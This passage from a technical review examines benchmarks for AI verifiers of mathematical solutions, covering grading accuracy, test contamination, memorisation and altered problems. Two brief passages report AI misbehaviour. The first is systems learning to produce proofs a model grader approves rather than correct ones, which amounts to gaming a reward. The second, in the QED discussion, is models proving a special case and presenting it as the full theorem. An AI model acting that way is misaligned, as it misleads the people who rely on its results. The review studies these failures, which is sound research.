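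Later in 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems. Human experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. The verifier sees only the problem and the solution, and classifies the solution as correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The four classes are about equally common, so random guessing is right about 25% of the time.

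OpenAI's o3 chose the right class most often, in 54.0% of cases. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO did so in 50.2%, but its average error was smaller, at 18.4% of the scale, or 1.3 points, compared with 20.2% for o3. Even a perfect grader would have an average error of 3.9%, because each class stands for a single number of points. A grader that always answered "almost correct" would have an average error of roughly 43%.

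Luong and colleagues also built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looks far more reliable. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' on the harder half of their proof-writing test and 0.96 on the easier half. But this grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines. Averaging over 30 problems also hides mistakes on individual proofs. If its grades were typically off by two points in random directions, a model's average would be off by only

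2 / √30 ≈ 0.4 points

Averaging doesn't help if the grader consistently scores a certain kind of proof too high. This can happen when a system revises its proofs until a model approves them, because the system may learn to produce proofs that the model approves rather than correct ones. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which tests such a system, treats expert grading as the standard and gaps between the automatic and human grades as possible signs of this problem.

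Researchers can also use human grades to train verifiers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 human-evaluated proofs by language models, including solutions to problems from the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad. A small model (8 billion parameters) trained on this data judged proofs as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as well as GPT-5, the best model tested. Part of its gain may come from learning how strict these particular graders were.

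### Errors in research papers

Olympiad proofs are a page or two long and use only school mathematics. To test verifiers on research, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from papers whose authors had admitted a mistake. Mathematicians often add a comment when they upload a new version of a paper to the preprint server arXiv. The researchers searched papers from 2023 to 2025 for comments about correcting a lemma, theorem or proposition, first with a text search and then with a small language model. They checked the results by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors.

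In one comment, for example, the author explains that the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong because it overlooks one of the two equations that define a set, and doesn't know whether the paper's main result is still true. Another comment is only about "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma, so some of the labelled errors may be slight.

The verifier receives the paper with the mistake and lists the places where it finds errors. It gets credit for an error if a language model judges that one of these places matches the location in the author's comment. It doesn't have to give the right reason, so a mistaken objection to Lemma 5 would count. A verifier that lists many places can get credit by luck. If a paper had 20 numbered results and the verifier named six at random, it would have a 30% chance of including any given error.

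Barkallah and colleagues used the benchmark to test pseudo-formalisation, which rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks. They also tried this method on Hard2Verify. A block may use the conclusions of other blocks, as long as the reasoning isn't circular. Fully formal proofs have a similar structure and can be checked mechanically by a computer, but translating current research into a formal language can take experts months or years. Pseudo-formal proofs are written in ordinary language, so a model still has to judge each block.

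The model might fix a mistake while rewriting the proof, and the verifier would then miss it. An optional stage therefore compares the new version with the original and repairs any differences. After the verifier checks the blocks, another model selects the objections that matter and matches each to its place in the original paper.

With GPT-5.4 mini, both direct checking and pseudo-formalisation missed roughly 40% of the known errors in the research papers, even after eight runs. Pseudo-formalisation found more errors than direct checking after any number of runs, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. This advantage also appeared with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers. On Hard2Verify, the two methods found about the same share of errors. The advantage on research papers fits the idea that short blocks help most when the text is long.

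Both methods listed several places per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed or didn't mention, so the measured precision is a lower bound. Recall was measured only on mistakes that someone had already found, and verifiers might do worse on those that authors and readers have missed.

A second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, requires the verifier to explain what is wrong. It uses AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referees assess the attempts. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Three are correct, and the other 13 contain 24 errors in total. In a single run with GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct checking. With either method, about three quarters of the verifier's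 objections were correct.

The difference in recall amounts to only about three errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports, looked for errors in the proofs, and decided which of its objections matched the list. If it misread a referee's point in the same way each time, the scores wouldn't show it. Leaving out proofs on which the referees disagreed probably made the test easier, as it may have in ProcessBench.

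## How much can a verifier gain from having seen the problem before?

ProcessBench takes its problems from public test sets, and copies of these problems circulate online with their answers and solutions. The web text used to train a language model may therefore include benchmark problems. Researchers call this overlap contamination. How much it inflates a verifier's score depends on what the model memorized.

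### What could have leaked

| What the training data contained | What a verifier could do with it | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | Recognise the topic and the usual approach | It reveals nothing about the solution being checked |
| The final answer | Reject every solution with a different answer | It doesn't show where the error is, or whether a right answer rests on sound reasoning |
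| A reference solution | Compare the two solutions and look for the point where they part | A sound solution can take another route |
| The error labels | Repeat the label | It works only for the exact solutions in the benchmark |

For each solution, ProcessBench's public data file could leak the problem, the steps, the name of the generator, a flag for whether the final answer is right, and the experts' label, but not a reference solution. For the cosine solution, the flag is "false" and the label is 2. A model that had memorised the file could get full marks without checking anything. The memorised labels wouldn't help with a new solution to the same problem, whereas a remembered answer or reference solution would help with every solution to it.

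Training data made for verifiers can also overlap with the test. PRM800K covers 12,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH, and Zheng and colleagues drew one of ProcessBench's tiers from MATH's test set. Developers who train a PRM on PRM800K therefore need to remove any shared problems, or they may test it on problems whose labelled solutions it was trained on.

### What the final answers alone would buy

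Suppose a verifier knows the final answer to every ProcessBench problem and nothing else. Like the answer checker in the comparison of the two difficulty studies, it rejects every wrong answer and accepts every right one, so it passes all the sound solutions. With W for the number of wrong answers and F for the number of flawed solutions, its catch rate is W/F, which gives

Balanced F1 = 2W / (F + W)

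| Tier | Flawed solutions caught | Balanced F1 for detecting a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 of 207 | 98.3% |
| MATH | 500 of 594 | 91.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 of 661 | 86.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 of 759 | 79.4% |

These scores look excellent, but they only measure whether the verifier detects that a solution is flawed. Published ProcessBench scores also require it to name the first error, which knowing the correct answer doesn't reveal. If the verifier picked a random step whenever a solution's answer was wrong, it would name the right step about 21% of the time on GSM8K and 14% on Omni-MATH, based on the rates Naagarajan and Streif calculated for random picks. Its balanced F1 would be about 33% and 17%, compared with about 20% and 15% for the best blind guesser, which doesn't know the answers.

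A capable verifier could even lose points by trusting the answer. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o located 45.2% of the errors and accepted 65.6% of the sound solutions, for a balanced F1 of 53.5%. If it accepted every solution with a right answer, it would accept 100% of the sound solutions but miss the errors in the third of the tier's flawed solutions that reach a right answer. If it had been locating errors equally often behind right and wrong answers, its localisation rate would fall to 30% and its balanced F1 to 46%. If all the errors it located had been behind wrong answers, its balanced F1 would rise to 62%. On GSM8K, where few right answers rest on flawed reasoning, it would gain between one and two points, assuming it had been locating both kinds of error equally often.

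These calculations don't account for the possibility that a verifier will keep looking for an error when it can detect that the answer is wrong. This might raise its localisation rate, but it could also lead it to flag the wrong step. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, verifiers that received the correct answer were more likely to flag a step after the first error.

### Missing the error despite having the answer

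Some benchmarks give the verifier the answer on purpose. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) supplies the reference answer with every solution and requires the verifier to judge whether both the result and the reasoning are right. In its simplest example, a solution uses the formula for circumference, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2 and gets 4π, which happens to be the correct area.

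A lucky guess is a response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Human annotators checked responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems and found lucky guesses in 17% of them. PRIME also includes wrong answers and fully correct solutions, so only its subset of lucky guesses isolates the errors that a verifier can't catch by remembering the answer.

The researchers started with more than seven million problems from university textbooks and exams. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b to remove problems without a single checkable answer. They had leading models attempt the rest and kept only the problems for which at least one model reached the textbook's answer. Several reasoning models wrote solutions, and gpt-oss-120b judged each solution eight times. The researchers kept the solutions that received mixed verdicts, and 18 experts labelled about 2,530 of them.

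Besides the easy cases, this selection removes flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b accepted all eight times, so the errors that model never detects are missing. The selection also puts gpt-oss-120b at a disadvantage in the test, because its verdicts were inconsistent on every solution that remains.

| Verifier | Final answer judged correctly | Whole solution judged correctly | Lucky guesses caught |
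|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.2% | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% | Not reported |

The first six verifiers are almost equally good at judging the final answer but differ tenfold in how many lucky guesses they catch. CompassVerifier's developers built it to compare answers, and the researchers ran it with its own prompt, so its low score partly reflects that purpose. Even so, the table shows that knowing the answer does little to help a verifier catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lose only two or three points when they have to judge the reasoning too.

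Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested whether these differences matter when a verifier supplies training rewards. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier. One version of the training rewarded any solution with the right answer, while the other also required sound reasoning. The stricter reward raised the average score over seven test sets from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger one. However, the larger model lost nearly ten points on one set of graduate-level questions.

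They then repeated the training with five different verifiers. The verifiers' accuracy on PRIME closely predicted how well the trained models did, with an R² (the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for) of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. In the same published figures, accuracy on final answers alone was a much weaker predictor, with R² values of 0.55 and 0.44, which supports the claim that checking the reasoning matters.

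However, the R² calculation covers only five verifiers and leaves out a sixth that the researchers also used for training, Math-Verify, a program that compares answers by rule. Math-Verify scored only 65.9% on PRIME, but the smaller model did slightly better after training with it than with CompassVerifier or Qwen3-4B. Including it lowers the R² to 0.58 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger. PRIME may be better for ranking language models as sources of reward than for comparing them with simple programs.

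### Have models seen the source problems?

Evidence of contamination in ProcessBench's source problems goes back to 2024. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The problems were designed to match GSM8K, one of ProcessBench's sources. When annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

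Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and those more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Even models with clear drops could solve new problems. For example, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower but still solved over half of GSM1k.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised text directly. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and let them continue. Given only the opening of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and worked out the correct answer, 7.

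Given incomplete problems from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any from LiveMathBench, a newer set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench. It need not have memorised the MATH-500 answers, because a model that restores the missing text can then solve the problem in the usual way, as Qwen2.5-7B did with the question about 2²⁴.

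A later test, in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), separates the two kinds of memory better. It makes a model answer without writing any reasoning, then compares the model's accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on versions that need the same steps but have new wording and numbers. A model that remembers the original answers should do better on the originals. The table gives the share of correct answers on MATH-500.

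| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 34.0% | 32.4% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 | 29.4% | 26.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 32.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 0.55 |

The last column converts the p-value of the comparison, p, into a score between 0.5 (no evidence) and 1. For p below about 0.37,

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)

Confidence = B / (1 + B)

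where B is the most that the result could favour contamination over its absence. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. The score is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who started at even odds, so GPT-4o's 0.98 doesn't mean that contamination is 98% likely.

A model's probabilities can show strong signs that it has seen a test set, even if it gains few extra right answers as a result. For the open models, Lan and colleagues could also measure the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 both clearly favoured the originals, with confidence above 0.998, but the advantage in right answers was only 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math and 3.4 for Qwen3.

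The advantage can disappear when the model is free to reason. Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of a sample of GSM8K problems known to be in its training data and 96.2% of the altered versions. These problems are so easy for the model that memory barely helped. Memory can help more on harder problems. When Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on reworded versions of half of Omni-MATH, it improved on the original problems in that half but not on the rest.

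That experiment also gives a hint about ProcessBench's hardest tier, which comes from Omni-MATH. On the half the researchers left out of training, contamination confidence was between 0.55 and 0.64 on all four measures. Qwen2.5-Math therefore showed little sign of remembering those answers, although it had clearly seen MATH.

### Does exposure help a verifier find errors?

The tests above measure how well models solve problems, not how well they find mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers often reject a correct answer to a hard problem because they solved it incorrectly themselves. A verifier that remembered the answer would avoid some of these false rejections. Remembering should therefore help most with sound solutions to problems the verifier can't solve on its own, and least with flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

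Process reward models (PRMs) may gain more from having seen a problem before than critic models that reason at length. A PRM scores each step without first working through the problem in writing, and Lan and colleagues found the clearest signs of memorization when models had to answer immediately. The claim about PRMs is an inference, because those tests measured problem solving rather than verification. A PRM that remembered the answer would also still need to identify which step leads away from it.

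Remembering a full reference solution should help a verifier more than remembering only the answer, but the available evidence suggests that even a full solution may not be enough. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* describes a test in which six models were given the correct solution and still failed to spot errors in flawed ones. The flawed solutions included 1,002 by students working on grade-school problems. A model that has to recall the solution from training would presumably do no better than one that can read it. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may make better use of a reference.

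Contamination could also produce more solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, because a generator that has memorized an answer can attach it to reasoning that doesn't support it. This would be a concern for ProcessBench's MATH tier, since eight of the benchmark's twelve generators are Qwen models. But Zheng and colleagues found that no generator had a notably higher rate of such solutions than the others. The rate is also higher on the newer, harder problem sets, whereas memorization should have the most effect on the older ones.

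The most direct test would compare error detection on problems that a verifier has seen and problems that it hasn't. MWP-MISTAKE, a test set that Singh and colleagues built in 2024, moves in this direction by comparing mistake detection on older and newer problem sets. But newer problems may also be harder, so a lower score on them isn't enough to show that memory inflated the older score. A second verifier, trained before either set existed, could help to separate the two:

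Inflation = (old − new, exposed verifier) − (old − new, unexposed verifier)

If the exposed verifier scored 80 on the old problems and 65 on the new ones, and the unexposed verifier scored 60 and 55, the estimated inflation would be ten points. Zhang, Da and colleagues made a similar check for GSM1k with two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out. Each model solved about the same share of problems in GSM1k as in GSM8K. The method is less reliable for verifiers because it assumes that harder problems lower both verifiers' scores by the same number of points, and on ProcessBench these drops varied widely.

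None of these studies measures how many points exposure adds to a verifier's score on ProcessBench, and the answer-only calculation shows only what is possible. Exposure might also exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021 and the two olympiad sets only since 2024. But exposure can't easily explain the largest differences between verifiers. Skywork-PRM-7B lost about twice as many points as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K between the easiest and hardest tiers, although both build on the same model and so started with the same exposure to the problems.

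### Recent, open-ended and private problems

The simplest remedy is to use problems that appeared after the verifier's training ended. In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) describe an automated system that searches new research papers for theorems with a single exact answer and turns them into questions. From one batch of about 4,000 papers, it extracted 14,747 theorems, of which 407 had a suitable form and 280 became usable questions. It can supply more than 70 new questions a month.

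A benchmark for verifiers needs labelled solutions as well as questions, and labelled solutions take far more work to produce. If three models each solved 70 new problems a month, experts would have 210 solutions to label. Hard2Verify's annotators took about two and a half hours per solution, so at their pace the labelling would take more than 500 hours a month. Planting errors would take less time, but it would raise the problems of realism described earlier.

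In open-ended problems, a verifier can't rely on a memorised final answer, but it can still use a memorised reference solution. Competition organisers often publish official proofs, and a verifier that has memorised one may detect when a solution leaves out a necessary case. It may also wrongly reject a valid proof that uses a different method.

Keeping the problems private offers stronger protection but makes results harder for others to reproduce. The protection is also incomplete, because testing a proprietary model means sending the problems to the company that runs it. Zhang, Da and colleagues believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but they still held back a small number of problems and never used them in their tests. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. A fixed date lets other researchers eventually check the work, but scores from new models need more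 caution after that date.

Hard2Verify's problems come from sources published in or after July 2024, so the verifiers that Pandit and colleagues tested in 2025 were less likely to have seen them before. Exposure was still possible, because a company can add training data until shortly before a release, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year after the earliest of these sources.

The protection is weaker for models released in 2026, because the problems and the benchmark had both been public for longer by then. Wang and colleagues at Amazon scored verifiers against the benchmark's step labels for *Reasoning Jury*, so the labels had reached people outside the team that made them. The proprietary models they tested, such as GPT-5.4, all came out after Pandit and colleagues had described the benchmark. People outside the companies don't know what the training data contained, so they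 can't assume that the test was new to these models.

Their scores show no sign of large-scale memorisation. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, whereas a model that had memorised most of the labels should have done far better. But a small gain from exposure could easily fall within the margin of error.

Two further tests would narrow this down. In the first, newer models would write new solutions to the same 80 problems, and experts would label them by the same rules. This would remove any benefit from memorised labels, though memorised official proofs would still help. In the second, the same models would solve unpublished problems of similar difficulty, which would remove that benefit too. If a verifier did equally well on the old and new solutions to the 80 problems but worse on the unpublished problems, the likely cause would be familiarity with the problems rather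 than with the labels.

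## Do verifiers check the steps or recognise a familiar form of problem?

A familiar form is a type of problem so common in a verifier's training data that the verifier can reproduce the usual solution without checking that it applies. This can mislead the verifier even on a problem that has been kept private, because the verifier can't have memorised the problem but may have trained on thousands like it.

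### One solution, two problems

In how many ways can five people sit at a round table, if rotations count as the same arrangement? The usual solution has three steps:

- Step 0: five people can fill five seats in 5! = 120 orders.
- Step 1: each circular arrangement appears five times among these, once per rotation, so divide by 5.
- Step 2: 120 / 5 = 24.

Now suppose the seats are numbered and it matters who sits in which one. Moving everyone one seat to the left produces a new arrangement, so we shouldn't divide by five and the answer is 120. The calculations in the solution above are still right and its steps still fit together, but step 1 is wrong, which can only be seen by checking it against the problem statement. A verifier that only recognises a round-table problem will accept the solution, while one that checks whether the division is justified will reject it.

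The familiar form can also cause false alarms, because a verifier that expects the division may reject a correct solution without it.

| Problem | Solution that divides by five (24) | Solution that stops at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations count as the same | Sound | Flawed |
| Numbered seats | Flawed | Sound |

A verifier that relies on the familiar form accepts the first solution and rejects the second under both problems, so two of its four verdicts are right. Any verifier that overlooks the difference between the problems and always gives the same solution the same verdict also has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however well it can check a calculation.

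*QED* (2026), which describes a multi-model system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that models sometimes create this kind of mismatch themselves by changing the problem. For example, they strengthened an assumption or proved a special case and presented it as the full theorem. Such a proof can be correct for the wrong problem, so the verifier has to compare it with the original statement. A single verifier that had to check the statement, citations and logic together tended to miss critical faults.

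### Four ways to alter a problem

Researchers alter well-known problems to test whether a model depends on their familiar form.

| Alteration | Example | Does the usual solution still work? |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Seat seven people instead of five | The method works, but the answer is 720 |
| Reversed question | There are 24 arrangements; how many people are there? | The solver has to work backwards |
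| Changed condition | Number the seats | The method fails |
| Redefined operation | "+" means "multiply", so 123 + 10 = 1,230 | Ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer |

Changing only the numbers in a problem is a weak test of a verifier. If the problem is about seating seven people and the solution is for five, the verifier can detect the mismatch by comparing the numbers. Numbering the seats instead leaves the number of people unchanged, so the verifier has to work out how the new condition affects step 1.

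### What altered problems show about solving

Much of the research on altered problems tests only whether models can solve them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. According to a summary in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem, and when extra clauses made the problems slightly harder, accuracy fell faster than the difficulty rose.

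*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. Simple changes kept the original solution method valid, while hard changes made it fail. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) cites the results on the hard changes as evidence that memorisation is a major bottleneck. However, a problem that needs a new method may also be harder in itself, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on the old method.

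In later tests, stronger models coped much better with at least one kind of alteration. Sun and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems, some with numbers ("He runs 60 meters each sprint") and some without. In the middle two columns of the table, the problems have twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones. For the last column, they instead removed the final sentence, which usually contains the question.

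| Model | Original | Irrelevant sentences without numbers | Irrelevant sentences with numbers | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 90.2% | 67.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 66.3% | 48.3% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 20.2% |

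Adding irrelevant numbers to the problems lowered o3's score by less than four points and Gemma-2-2B's by more than fifty. Some of o3's losses may not be failures of reasoning. In one example, it correctly calculated that Scotland has 44 unmanned ruined castles, then worked out the cost of a payment plan and the number of paintball guns, both from the irrelevant sentences.

The last column looks like stronger evidence of memorisation, because the 13 models answered 20% to 37% of the problems without seeing the question. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on memory or matching patterns. In the correct answers they examined, the models gave the same reasoning as they did for the full problems.

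But a reader can often guess the missing question. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Most people would guess that the question is about his profit, which is $70,000. The study's main results do not control for such guesses.

The published scores fit this explanation rather well. Without the question, every model from Gemma-2-2B to o3 kept between 30% and 40% of its original accuracy, as would happen if any reader could guess the question in about a third of the problems. Memorisation could produce the same pattern only if it helped very different models to a similar degree. Researchers could tell guessing from memorisation by also removing the questions from new problems of the same kind, such as those in GSM1k. If models did as well on the new problems as on the old ones, they must have been guessing the questions.

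O'Brien and colleagues made the usual answers wrong by changing the rules of arithmetic. Their benchmark, MatheMagic, takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and applies one of nine changes, such as reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to every result. A program generates new test problems each time, so a model can't memorise them. Some prompts state the changed rule, while others only give examples and the model has to infer it.

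| Model | No rule or examples | Rule only | 512 examples only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 83.5% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8% | 81.7% | 51.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 71.4% | 47.2% | 76.9% |

Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20% of the problems, which explains the first column. With only a few examples, models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, they tried to follow the new rule but made other mistakes. Extra training in mathematics made the results worse. After 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%, while the mathematical version scored 20.4%, about the same as ordinary arithmetic would. GPT-5 scored 96.4% when given a description and examples, which shows that a strong model can mostly set the familiar rules aside under those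 conditions.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) changed the form of the answer instead, replacing the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", so that the model had to reject every remaining option. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and by 50% on a private set. Leaked questions can't easily explain the fall on the private set, but models may have learned from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is often an option and seldom the right one. The fall varied widely between models. On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini went from 89% to 65% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

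### Solving and checking can come apart

None of these results shows how well a verifier would check a solution to an altered problem. A model might start solving the numbered-seats problem in the usual way, but notice the mistake when it has to decide whether the division in someone else's step 1 is valid. Or it might solve the problem correctly, but accept a fluent wrong solution because it checks only the calculation.

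*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how well models check solutions, and included altered versions of GSM8K problems. The benchmark has three kinds of problem-solution pairs, 3,000 in total.

| Version | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 692 | 726 | 1,418 |
| Reversed problem | 622 | 738 | 1,360 |
| Solution written as a program | 113 | 109 | 222 |

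In one reversed problem, Tom gets X car washes a month at $15 each and pays $720 a year, and the solver has to find X. The solution sets up 180X = 720 and correctly gets X = 4. In a program-style example, Chester eats three eggs a day for 30 days and then five a day for another 30. The program's first step wrongly sets the number of months at three eggs a day to 2.

A small model trained on grade-school mathematics, MetaMath-7B, wrote all the solutions. Annotators decided whether each was sound and, if not, recorded the first error and explained it. The verifier has to do the same. Its MR-Score combines its results on the three tasks:

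MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the verifier's verdicts on whole solutions agree with the labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and is about zero for random verdicts. Step accuracy is the localisation rate. Reason accuracy is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier both names the first error and explains it correctly. For GPT-4, the calculation is

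0.2 × 0.614 + 0.3 × 0.523 + 0.5 × 0.430 ≈ 0.495

People judged the explanations. When GPT-4 Turbo judged them instead, GPT-4's score was 0.512.

| Model | GSM8K problems solved | First errors located | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 52.3% | 0.495 |
| Claude 2 | 88.0% | 21.0% | 0.191 |
| MetaMath-70B | 82.3% | 1.4% | 0.013 |
| WizardMath-70B | 81.6% | 0.4% | 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 11.4% | 0.097 |
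| Llama-2-70B, trained to find errors | 74.3% | 20.8% | 0.105 |

GPT-3.5 and MetaMath-70B solved about the same share of GSM8K problems, but GPT-3.5 located eight times as many errors, even though MetaMath's training data included reversed GSM8K problems. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the specialised models can imitate solutions without understanding them well enough to judge other solutions. But these models had learned mainly to write solutions, so they may also have struggled because grading was unfamiliar. All the models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current verifiers.

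Training on errors helped less than the last row suggests. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on about 9,000 graded solutions to original GSM8K problems, with errors inserted by GPT-4. The model caught 73% of the flawed solutions in the benchmark but accepted only 32% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 53%, close to chance, although its MR-Score was slightly higher than GPT-3.5's.

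Zeng and colleagues don't report each model's score by version, so we can't tell from their results whether verifiers do worse on altered problems. They note that many of the 99 errors that Llama 2 both located and explained were in reversed or program-style cases, although it had trained only on original problems. But 54% of the benchmark's flawed solutions belong to those two versions, so a verifier that did equally well on all three versions would have about half its successes on them.

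In two of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes on both an altered problem and an ordinary one. In a reversed problem about buying baseballs, it rejected the correct equation 112 − 3x = 85 and gave 3x = 112 − 85 as the correction, which is the same equation rearranged. It also accepted a solution to an ordinary problem that calculated 11/8 of $72 as $90 instead of $99.

Separate scores for each version of a problem would still not isolate the effect of altering it. MetaMath-7B wrote a new solution for each version, so the errors changed along with the problem. A lower score on reversed problems could mean that the verifier relied on recognising a familiar form of problem, or that MetaMath-7B's errors on those problems were harder to detect.

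### Keeping the solution and changing the problem

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by keeping the solution fixed. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and scored them with a small open PRM from the Skywork family. They then rescored the same solutions after removing the problem, replacing it with a different one or replacing its numbers with random ones. Removing the problem changed the scores least and randomising its numbers changed them most, with the largest changes on GSM8K.

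Removing the problem also made little difference to how well the PRM chose between solutions. Over four test sets, the generator averaged 64.4% without the PRM. When the PRM chose the best of 16 solutions, the average rose to 66.5% with the problem in its input and 66.1% without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question.

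The evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Solutions often restate the important parts of the problem, so the PRM may have recovered the missing information from them. All 16 candidates also address the same problem, so the PRM can often pick a good one just by comparing their reasoning. The large effect of changing the problem's numbers could even be a good sign, because a solution that uses the old numbers is usually wrong for the new problem and should score lower.

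Xu and colleagues measured the size of each score change but not its direction. They also didn't test whether scores crossed the acceptance threshold, so the results don't show how often the verdict would have changed.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses pairs of answers with known verdicts to test programs that compare final answers. It rewrites a correct answer in a mathematically equivalent form (1/2 could become 0.5, for example), so any program that rejects the new form must be wrong. Two configurations of the same software library differed by 26 points on this test and disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The rewriting leaves the right verdict unchanged, but to detect reliance on a familiar form of problem, researchers need pairs in which a small change to the problem reverses the right verdict.

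### A paired test for familiar forms

A suitable test would show the verifier the same solution twice, once with the original problem and once with an altered problem that makes one step invalid. Each version would be shown in a separate session with the same prompt. The table gives invented results for 100 pairs.

| Verdict with the original | Verdict with the altered problem | Likely meaning | Pairs |
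|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | The verifier took account of the change | 55 |
| Accept | Accept | It missed the change or its consequence | 35 |
| Reject | Reject | It is too strict | 8 |
| Reject | Accept | Its verdict changed the wrong way | 2 |

The acceptance rate on the originals, A, is 90%, and the catch rate on the altered problems, C, is 63%. A useful score is the share of verdicts that changed the right way minus the share that changed the wrong way:

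Net change = 55% − 2% = 53% = A + C − 100%

Subtracting verdict changes in the wrong direction from those in the right direction keeps a verifier from gaining points through inconsistent verdicts. For example, a verifier that ignores the condition and randomly accepts any solution 80% of the time will change its verdict the right way in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) and the wrong way in another 16%, for a net change of zero.

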